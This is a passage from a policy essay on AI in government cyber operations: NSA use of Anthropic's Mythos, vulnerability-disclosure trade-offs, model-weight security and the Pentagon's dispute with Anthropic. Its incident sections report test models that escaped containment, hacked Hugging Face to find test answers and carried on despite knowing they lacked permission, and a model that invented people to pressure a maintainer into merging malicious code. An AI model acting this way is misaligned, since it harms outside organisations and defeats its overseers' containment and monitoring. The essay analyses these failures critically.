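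Headlines that say the NSA is "using" Mythos could therefore mean several things. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the agency first ran Mythos on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's, and by June had begun exploring offensive use. In August the New York Times, citing current and former officials, reported that the NSA was testing the defences of American military networks and assessing whether Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency can look for weaknesses in a network without breaking in, but it has little reason to look unless it might later do so.

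Neither the NSA nor Anthropic has publicly clarified whether the agency uses Mythos for attack. DiMolfetta notes that when Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, discussed AI models in August, he did not say which ones the agency was using. In May, Anthropic had declined to discuss its work with the agency because the work was classified. The reports together make it likely that the NSA was preparing to use Mythos for attack, but they do not show whether it has done so.

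An episode in June shows how easily people can mistake defensive work for attack. Senator Mark Warner said Rudd had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems "in hours". Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that The Economist's defence editor later cited an American official who said Warner had misunderstood. The NSA's own testers had been trying to break into internal networks to find and fix weaknesses.

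### What Cyber Command wants from AI

In spring 2026, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then Cyber Command's chief AI officer for both attack and defence, said the command intended to use the strongest models available, whoever made them. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* reports that he was building systems that let operators switch between models, including Chinese open-weight ones.

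Novotny said that the command knew how to keep a model away from hospitals and schools, and would test that these restrictions worked. He also ruled out fully autonomous use. But a person who approves an operation at the start may not be able to follow a model that takes thousands of steps afterwards, so human control depends largely on how often the model has to stop for approval.

*Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the command requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" programme in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for 2027. Rudd puts the budget he controls at nearly $4 billion. He told the Senate that the command used AI to collect data and detect intruders, and also for "exploitation" and "maneuver", military terms that include getting into an opponent's network and moving around inside it. Some pilot projects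 were already affecting operations. Matishak's sources describe these efforts as scattered, and one official said everyone was doing their own "home brew" version.

Lori Reynolds, a retired general who led the Marine Corps' cyber forces, doubts that constant operations abroad will be enough. She told a conference that the military had built its model of persistent engagement around a small number of sophisticated adversaries, and that AI would strain that model. She advised the military to keep confronting attackers far from home but also to "learn to fight hurt", which is an argument for resilience.

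### A flaw can be fixed or kept

American hospitals run much of the same software as other countries' foreign ministries. If the NSA finds a flaw in Windows and tells Microsoft, the patch protects everyone who installs it, including a foreign ministry. If the NSA keeps the flaw secret so that it can break into the ministry, the hospitals remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

The NSA has both reported software flaws and kept them secret for its own use. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a Windows flaw that let attackers make malicious software look trustworthy, and Microsoft fixed it. The agency had also discovered the flaw behind the 2017 WannaCry attack, and the Washington Post reported that the NSA had used this flaw for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen its exploit, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then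 published. WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments.

The American government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies. Under the rules that the White House published in November 2017, a case goes through these steps:

1. An agency that finds or buys a flaw unknown to the public reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. The agency recommends disclosing the flaw or keeping it.
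2. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies the other agencies on the Equities Review Board. They include the CIA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy.
3. Any agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to agree or object. If one objects, specialists from the agencies involved have seven business days to look for a compromise.
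4. If they fail, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, officials try to tell the software's maker within seven business days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board looks at the case again each year.

The agencies consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much damage the flaw could do. They weigh that against the flaw's value for intelligence or military operations and ask whether another method would work equally well. They also consider the effect on companies and allies if the public learned that the government had kept the flaw secret.

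The process makes an exception when an agreement with a partner or a sensitive operation limits what an agency may reveal. The agency can then report the flaw directly to the board's chair instead of submitting it for the usual review. If the NSA's secret contract with Anthropic restricted what the agency could tell others about flaws found with Mythos, it might report some of them this way, but outsiders cannot check this.

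Little is public about the results. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its own review. That figure doesn't show how dangerous the other 9 per cent were, or how long the agency had used the 91 per cent before disclosing them. Intelligence officials later told Congress that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had kept in an earlier year. They did not publish how many it was still keeping. AI could overwhelm a process of this size. If the NSA's models found 1,000 new flaws a month, agencies would have to review about 48 each working day.

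### Why both sides may keep their flaws

In *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (2010), Tyler Moore, Allan Friedman and Ariel Procaccia used game theory to model two countries that search the same software for flaws. Each country decides whether to report the flaws it finds or stockpile them for attack. The outcome depends on the countries' technical skill and on how much they care about the harm that unrepaired flaws do to their own societies. If they care only about gaining an advantage over each other, an arrangement where both report everything is not stable, because either could do better by stockpiling flaws while the other reports them.

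The central trade-off is between reporting a flaw and keeping it for attacks. In an example with invented values, country A has found a flaw. A gains 10 points if it uses the flaw to attack country B and loses 20 if B uses it to attack A. While the flaw stays open, A also loses 3 points from the damage criminals do to its citizens. If A reports the flaw, the maker fixes it and A scores zero. If A keeps it, A's average score depends on how likely B is to find it too and on what B does with the flaws it finds.

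| B's policy | A's score from keeping the flaw, if B has a 5% chance of finding it | A's score, if B has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| B keeps its flaws | 6 | −3 |
| B reports its flaws | 6.65 | 3.5 |

In the first row, for example, A gains 10, loses 3 to criminals and has a 5 or 50 per cent chance of losing another 20. In the second row, B's discovery leads to a patch, which takes A back to zero.

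At 5 per cent, A should keep the flaw whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both stockpile. At 50 per cent, A does better by reporting if B stockpiles, but by stockpiling if B reports, so each country would like the other to tell the makers. Both will report everything only if the damage at home exceeds the 10 points that an attack is worth.

AI could therefore make disclosing a software flaw more attractive. It raises the chance that a rival finds the same flaw, and it raises the damage at home because criminals can download capable models too. But a government will weigh these risks properly only if its decision-makers care as much about protecting hospitals as about spying on foreign ministries.

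### How fast a hoard loses value

The RAND data described earlier suggest that outsiders find about 5.7 per cent of a private collection of secret flaws in a year. At that rate, a government with 100 such flaws would still have 84 secret ones after three years. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50 per cent, it would have 12 or 13. Nobody has measured the new rate, but far more people now have a capable model, and they are finding far more flaws. According to IAPS, an AI model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 in open-source software.

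An agency with better models than the public has, or with secret knowledge of a foreign system, may discover flaws that nobody else's model will find for years. It has the strongest reason to keep these flaws secret, and doing so poses less risk to the public because criminals are less likely to find them.

AI also helps agencies find new software flaws faster when they can no longer exploit old ones. A government that can find a new flaw whenever it needs one could disclose most of what it finds with little harm to its operations. But it would also have less reason to use the flaws it keeps sparingly, so it could carry out more attacks even with a smaller stockpile.

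A government could disclose a flaw in a common product early and still have some chance of using it to break in, so the choice between fixing a flaw and keeping it for attacks is less strict than it sounds. With AI, an agency can build an exploit from the patch within hours. A foreign ministry that takes three months to install the patch is open to attack for that long, while a hospital that installs it promptly is safe during that time.

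### When the NSA chooses the models and uses them

As the NSA's director, Rudd decides which models count as covered frontier models, and he also commands the force that would use them for attack. The NSA also runs the secretariat that handles security flaws. The same agency can therefore help decide which models the government sees early, use them to search for flaws before most defenders can, and recommend keeping the flaws it finds secret.

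This arrangement makes it tempting to set the threshold low, since a lower threshold covers more models. It also gives software makers a reason to worry. The June order has rules to protect the developer's model, but Microsoft would want to know what happens to any flaws in Windows that officials use the model to find.

The NSA faces some checks. Its director has to consult other officials, the scheme is voluntary, and the developer keeps its own copy of the model. If Anthropic's staff search the same code during the government's 30 days of early access and report what they find, the NSA cannot keep those flaws secret for long. This is a good reason for developers to continue their own searches while the government has a model.

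The scheme also has limited reach. DiMolfetta reports that the White House told developers in August that the testing programme would not cover open-weight models. The NSA's decision can therefore delay a hospital's access to a closed American model while an attacker downloads an open-weight Chinese one.

Rudd argues that holding both roles is faster, because one commander can see the intelligence and act on it without negotiating between agencies. There is also a defensive case for having the NSA run the test, since its hackers know what a dangerous model would look like. Kosiba promised that a human would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. Those checks should help prevent illegal surveillance, but they do not settle whether the agency should tell Microsoft about a flaw it may lawfully keep secret.

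### How a rival sees it

In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself may make others feel less safe and respond in ways that leave everyone worse off. The problem is worst when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A neighbour can be fairly sure why a government is buying concrete for bunkers, but it is harder to tell why a government is using a model to search Windows for flaws, because the search is the same whether the results go to Microsoft to be patched or to Cyber Command for use in attacks.

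To Beijing, an American clearinghouse for unpatched flaws, an NSA test for new models and an AI developer's engineers working inside the agency could all look like parts of one programme. Rudd encourages this view by saying that sharing information with more than a hundred companies both helps them defend themselves and improves the command's ability to act against attackers. The hunt forward missions similarly protect the host country and teach Americans how their rivals operate.

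Americans have read a Chinese programme in the same way. Since September 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. The rule's official purpose is to get flaws fixed. Microsoft argued in 2022 that the rule probably let the Chinese state stockpile flaws as weapons, citing an increase in Chinese groups' use of zero-days. American officials who share this suspicion can hardly expect China to accept Gold Eagle as purely defensive. Rudd told the Senate that China was gaining influence across the Pacific while describing its own actions as purely defensive.

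Chinese officials were accusing the NSA of cyberattacks well before it had Mythos. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged NSA agents and accused them of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the agency of a long campaign against the centre that keeps China's official time. These accusations may be false or exaggerated, but they came first, so cooperation with AI developers cannot have created the suspicion. Reports of Anthropic engineers at the NSA do, however, give Chinese officials a reason to extend it to American AI companies. China might then restrict American security products or speed up its own search for software flaws.

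The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. Axios reported in September, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), that they would hold a dialogue on AI, and the United States announced a channel for AI incidents. These steps are evidence against the strongest version of the dilemma, in which suspicion makes all cooperation impossible. They are weaker evidence that either side trusts the other's account of its defences, because rivals also need to talk when they expect the worst.

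An incident channel is most useful for accidents. In AISI's tests in July, AI models acted against real people and organisations without permission. If an American model did the same to a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick call with the technical details and an offer to help stop the model could prevent retaliation. But the officials would have to believe the caller, even though a government that had sent the model deliberately would make the same call.

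Washington and Moscow set up a similar line for cyber incidents in 2013. In October 2016, the Obama administration used a channel linked to it to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The message got through, but the dispute over what Russia had done continued for years. The channel with China can clear up misunderstandings, but it will help less when China has correctly concluded that the NSA is in its networks.

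### Possible remedies

One proposal is to separate offensive work from defensive work. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended separate leaders for the NSA and Cyber Command, and a separate agency for the NSA's defensive work. Neither happened, and in 2016 the NSA merged its offensive and defensive staff more closely. For AI, the government could let CAISI or CISA decide which models are covered, with the NSA only advising.

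The objection to splitting the NSA is that skilled people are scarce and that separating the agencies would slow down warnings. CISA is also short of staff. Britain has compromised by keeping the NCSC within GCHQ, an intelligence agency, but giving it its own head and public role. British companies work with it willingly, though they too have to trust that it passes on the flaws GCHQ finds. Moving the decision about covered models would be a smaller change than splitting the NSA and would remove the most obvious conflict of interest.

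Congress could instead require agencies to disclose flaws they find with AI, on the reasoning that if a commercial model can find a flaw, somebody else's model soon will. The NSA would object that its rivals have no such duty and that it would lose valuable intelligence. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because people and models often search together, so an agency could credit the discovery to a person.

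A time limit on keeping any flaw secret, however the agency found it, would avoid the last problem. For example, an agency might have to tell the maker about a flaw after 90 days unless the review board voted for an extension. If outsiders find 5.7 per cent of secret flaws in a year, the chance that one of them finds a given flaw within 90 days is about 1.4 per cent. At 50 per cent a year, the chance is about 16 per cent. The limit should therefore be shorter when rediscovery is more common, and the government would need to measure rediscovery to set it. Makers would also need enough staff to handle the additional reports.

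A developer can also set limits by contract. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) reports that the classified contract Anthropic and the government were completing in May omitted the "any lawful use" clause at the centre of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The contract would also bar using the model on Americans' data. Officials said the spy agencies could easily accept this, because the law already restricts their surveillance of Americans, and that the White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies.

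Those terms protect Americans' privacy, but they don't make a hospital any safer from a flaw the NSA has found in its software. A developer could also ask for a term requiring the agency to submit every flaw it finds with the model to the equities process, without using the exception for partner agreements, and for a yearly public count.

All such terms are hard to enforce. A company may not be able to see what an agency does with its model on a classified network, and even engineers placed inside the agency may know only part of it. An agency that dislikes one developer's terms can also turn to another developer. DiMolfetta reports that in June the president directed intelligence and defence agencies to buy from a diverse group of suppliers. Novotny's systems at Cyber Command let operators replace one company's model with another's, or with an open-weight model that comes with no such contract.

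## Security failures at the AI developers

Contracts that limit an agency's use of a model do not bind a thief who copies its weights. The fifth premise of the argument for cooperation is that working together creates no larger risks of its own. That premise is doubtful if governments rely on companies that cannot prevent the theft of their models or stop those models from getting into other people's computers.

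### What a thief would gain

A model's weights are the most expensive thing a developer makes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief with the weights pays only to run the model and can use it as freely as an open-weight one.

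A thief who stole Mythos Preview's weights on launch day would have avoided a 20 to 30 week wait for a comparable open-weight model. The weights could also have been stolen before launch. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a problem in the model's training in February, about two months before the launch. Someone who copied the finished weights in March could have started searching for software flaws before most defenders did. Developers also keep some research models for internal use only, so a thief might steal a model that outside defenders never get.

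A foreign intelligence service would probably keep a stolen model to itself. Hospitals would still have their head start against criminals, but software makers would keep planning repairs around the same deadline even though one dangerous attacker already had the model. A criminal might sell or publish the weights, which would end the head start against everyone.

The theft of one model harms cyber defence for only a limited time, because attackers can expect an equivalent open-weight model within months. Stolen know-how may matter for longer. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that training methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can pass some of them on. A rival that learned a better method could use it in successive models, shortening defenders' head start each time.

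### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of AI developers, and defined five levels of security for model weights. Each level describes the attackers that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Regular updates, a second login check |
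| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Few people with access, software that hinders copying, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Purpose-built sites and specially sourced hardware, planned years ahead |

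The limit on how fast data can leave works because frontier models are large. If a model's weights fill two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte per second, copying takes 23 days, which gives the company much longer to notice.

Developers do not publish which level they have reached. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts them at roughly level 3. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most were between levels 2 and 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. Both estimates are judgements, not audit results. If they are about right, the companies could stop most criminal gangs but not a determined foreign intelligence service.

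Staying at level 3 is also getting harder. RAND sorted attackers by what they could do in 2024, but criminals can now download models that write exploits. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal from the think tank Institute for Progress, RAND's lead author Sella Nevo expects AI to make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous to AI developers.

Some intruders need little skill. In April, a group got into Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. As far as is publicly known, the group used the model but didn't copy its weights, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access.

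Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort early that month because it expected well-resourced attackers to want Mythos. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. These are the right kind of measures by RAND's standards, but Anthropic set the targets itself and did not say which RAND security level the measures reach.

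### What only a state can supply

A developer can hire guards and encrypt its files, but it has no spies to warn it that a foreign intelligence service is planning a break-in. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal model weights also includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. A developer can't easily find out that a job applicant works for a foreign service. A commercial background check may reveal a false degree, but an intelligence agency may recognise the applicant's name from an intercepted message. Governments also have long experience of building sites that can withstand an armed break-in or electronic eavesdropping.

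President Trump signed a memorandum on this kind of help, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), on 5 June 2026, three days after his executive order. It gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. This wording is looser than DiMolfetta (2026) suggests in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, which reported on 8 June that the memorandum directs agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres that run them.

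The partnerships may include threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint exercises to find weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them, better physical and cyber security for data centres, and research that companies cannot do alone. But developers can decline all of it, and the memorandum sets no minimum level of security for those that accept. Trump separately asked for a plan for high-security computing facilities, which would serve the government's own military and intelligence work.

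Nevo wants a national effort to reach level 5. Even if it began now, the buildings and hardware would take years, so they would protect later models rather than the ones defenders are using today. Warnings and vetting could help much sooner.

The state's help has limits too. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, and the NSA lost control of the exploit later used in the WannaCry attack. Vetting can also exclude people a developer needs. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and losing some of them might leave a developer with fewer people to protect its systems.

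### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards and believed it had cut them off from the internet. The models reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face's systems and searched them for the answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

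OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and copied private test material into a public collection. They also took control of an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. In an earlier update, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had used four accounts on other services. OpenAI's own customers were unaffected.

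The isolation failed because the models found flaws that nobody knew about, but people also missed chances to stop them. In late May, one OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not realise what this meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

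Hugging Face noticed the attack first and stopped it. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose models had carried it out. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that it was responsible. It has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme.

According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. OpenAI locked away the prototype and paused part of the training of its newest models. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI also let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how the models had behaved and publish their own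 report.

### One contractor, several developers

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake. The tests took place in an environment run by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills.

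OpenAI's models had used the same environment. In OpenAI's (2026) account of 4 August, a made-up target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model attacked the real one. Irregular found no damage beyond that site's own data.

A day later, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access. Reuters cites a report in The Information that the model also altered the other company's internal systems. Simon and Huo (2026) noted in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* that Meta's statement was brief and vague. Meta did not name the victim, though it told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full account. Earlier that week, before Meta's disclosure, the White House had invited Meta and its rivals to discuss the voluntary testing framework.

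Google was the last developer to confirm an incident. It eventually acknowledged that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026). Four competing developers had therefore relied on the same contractor, and the same fault affected at least three of them. Irregular says it has fixed the problem and is writing guidance on how to run such tests safely.

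### A test run by a government

AISI deliberately connected its July test to the internet, but the models still took 19 unauthorised actions. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They occurred in 10 of 122 attempts at a hacking exercise. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

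AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because somebody was alert. Nobody had told the models how they were allowed to use the internet or monitored the tests live. In some attempts, faulty instructions also led the model to treat the exercise as impossible to solve within the rules. AISI admits that it did not reconsider internet access quickly enough as models improved.

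AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, shut the tests down within an hour and published its findings on 4 August. It alerted GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, and contacted others who were affected. OpenAI says it heard from AISI only on 3 August, six days after the discovery. That was a long delay between partners, because OpenAI could have used the time to check whether the same model had misbehaved elsewhere.

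In this case the government had to correct its own practices. AISI is adding live monitoring and now requires its staff to justify giving a model internet access. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that AISI also began searching about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour. The Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, did not immediately answer when The Record asked whether anyone had contacted the police.

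### The American government's websites

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. The agents had read public information, and OpenAI found no sign that they had entered accounts or changed anything. The company found the activity during a wider review of how its agents had used the internet in training and testing.

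The more serious finding that day came from Transluce, an outside research lab that evaluates AI. According to Huamani and Burke (2026), *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a basic hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department checked its systems and found no effect. Transluce also found unauthorised activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at websites in five states, but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

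Nobody seems to have been harmed, but a department that notices such an attempt cannot easily tell whether it came from a stray test or a foreign spy unless the developer checks its records and answers quickly.

### Are the developers unfit partners?

Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's employees made the important decisions at each step before the Hugging Face attack, including how to test a model of unknown ability and how soon to restart. Woodward and Rogoyski object to headlines about models that had "gone rogue", because these draw attention away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the tests. They slightly overstate their case when they say that the models did what they had been instructed to do, since OpenAI's records show that some agents recognised that they were probably acting without permission and carried on, while others refused. This hardly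 excuses the company, because a model that ignores its limits needs better containment.

The case against the developers is stronger because outsiders found these problems. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI did, and Transluce found the attempt on the Education Department. It is risky to give secret intelligence or a list of unpatched flaws to a company that takes almost eight weeks to understand what its own models are doing.

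The incidents may also be a reason for more shared testing and reporting. A disclosure by OpenAI led Anthropic to discover three break-ins. If somebody had noticed and reported Gemini's attacks promptly in May, Irregular might have fixed its environment before some of the other developers' tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling for "a broader conversation" about safe evaluation, and OpenAI has promised to bring together rival developers, outside testers and national AI institutes to work on common standards.

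Anthropic has already asked its outside testers to confirm before each test that the model is isolated, to check that the task can be solved, to state clearly what is off limits and to monitor the test live. Checking that the task can be solved is important because, in OpenAI's test, 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves had never been solved by any of its models.

Voluntary reporting weakens this reading, because each company chose what to reveal and when, and Meta revealed very little. Outside investigators can partly make up for that, though a company could choose not to invite any. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to give METR access to its staff and test records for an initial eight weeks.

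The fifth premise depends on whether cooperation with governments caused the incidents, and for the most part it did not. OpenAI was running its own test when its models attacked Hugging Face, and Irregular is a private contractor. These break-ins could have happened without any such cooperation, and officials would have understood less about them. AISI's test is the exception because a government ran it, but it caused no known harm.

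The incidents are therefore a weak reason to prevent cooperation between governments and developers, but a good reason to attach conditions to it. An agency could require a developer to show that it can contain its models and protect their weights before trusting it with secrets. Officials would also have to consider more than new releases. Woodward and Rogoyski complain that regulators focus on the terms of model releases and pay too little attention to containment. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face was never meant for release, so a pre-release review might have missed it.

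### How links give intruders more ways in

Working together can make an AI developer and a government agency easier to steal from, even if both are careful. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* examines the links between AI developers and the Energy Department's laboratories, some of which maintain US nuclear weapons. The classified weapons systems are on separate networks, but much of the AI work takes place on less protected ones. An intruder looking for a developer's trade secrets could also find information about nuclear weapons.

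The American government might then mistake commercial theft for preparation for an attack on its nuclear forces, and retaliate more harshly than it otherwise would. CSIS thinks this prospect could deter some thieves. The same mistake could also turn a minor break-in into an international crisis. As the laboratories become harder to break into, attackers have more reason to go after their partners. CSIS cites Silk Typhoon, a group linked to China that used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to take data from valuable targets.

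A security failure at a developer can also endanger the state. Nguyen and Horowitz point out in an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that America's military and intelligence agencies now run on AI infrastructure they do not own. An intruder who disrupts a developer or its cloud supplier could therefore disrupt an agency without entering the agency's network.

Giving a government agency a copy of a model's weights creates a second place from which they can be stolen. Suppose a developer working alone has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a year, and the government's warnings and vetting cut that to 6 per cent. In return, an agency gets a copy to run on its own network. If the agency has a 3 per cent chance of losing its copy, the chance of theft from at least one of the two places is about 9 per cent, slightly lower than before. If the agency's chance is 5 per cent,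 the total is nearly 11 per cent, and the partnership has made theft more likely.

The figures are invented, but they suggest deciding on each link separately. An agency can use a model through the developer's service without keeping a copy, at least for unclassified work. CSIS recommends strict identity checks for anyone who uses data from the laboratories, and keeping the most sensitive data inside them. Much of the help that only a state can give needs no permanent connection between the two networks. For example, an official can meet with a developer to warn it about a foreign operation, or vet a job applicant.

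## Control over access by companies and governments

An agency that uses a model through the developer's service doesn't have to protect a copy of the weights. But the developer, or a government with power over it, can end the service. A defence that relies on a model is therefore only as dependable as the agreement to supply it. Whether the fifth premise holds depends partly on how much harm defenders would suffer if they lost access to these models.

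A hospital whose security team keeps its expected losses from attacks at £100,000 a year might use an AI model to reduce them to £60,000. If it then loses access to the model, its losses return to £100,000, so it is no worse off than before. But if it had dismissed the team because the model did most of the work, its losses might run at £70,000 a year with the model and £200,000 without it. Leaving aside the savings on wages, its expected losses would then be lower than the original £100,000 only if it went without the model for less than about 12 weeks a year. The real limit is probably shorter, because criminals can learn of an outage from the news and attack while it lasts.

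### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations, so these were not in dispute.

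On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a legal term for the danger that an adversary might sabotage a national security system. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to switch. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

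The Pentagon worried that commanders could not plan around a tool whose maker might object during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war. He later said its leaders had suggested that the Pentagon call them in real time to ask for exceptions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He argues that a supplier of such important technology should not reserve control over lawful military uses.

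This is a fair concern about any supplier, but the evidence in the California case made it look weaker for Claude. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot change or switch off a model after delivering it. Anthropic could train its next model to behave differently, but the Pentagon tests new models before using them. Tests can miss hidden behaviour, but this is equally true of other developers' models.

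Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had labelled it under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government-wide ban in late March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, although the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was likely to appeal.

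The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on the other label. In April it refused to suspend the label while the case continued. *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that two of the three judges questioned in May whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth. On 25 September the court upheld the label 2–1. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design".

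On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, and civilian agencies can use it.

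### What the ban did to defenders

The ban extended to agencies that had no part in the dispute. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, told its staff to block Anthropic's tools for all its users. The Treasury, which now manages Gold Eagle, stopped using them entirely. The agency that maintains American nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work that used Claude. About five weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos Preview.

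By then, Judge Lin had blocked the ban for civilian agencies, but officials were slow to say what these agencies could do. In June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, found that agencies wanted the model but had no guidance from the White House. The dispute may therefore have contributed to CISA's nine-week wait for full access, though nobody has shown this.

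MeriTalk reported that after the split rulings in the spring, Pentagon contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department but could use it elsewhere. A company that writes software for both airlines and the air force could therefore use Claude to look for flaws in the airline software but not in the military software. Meanwhile the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos itself. The contractor could use OpenAI's models on the military software, so it probably lost some convenience and a second model to check its code more than it lost protection.

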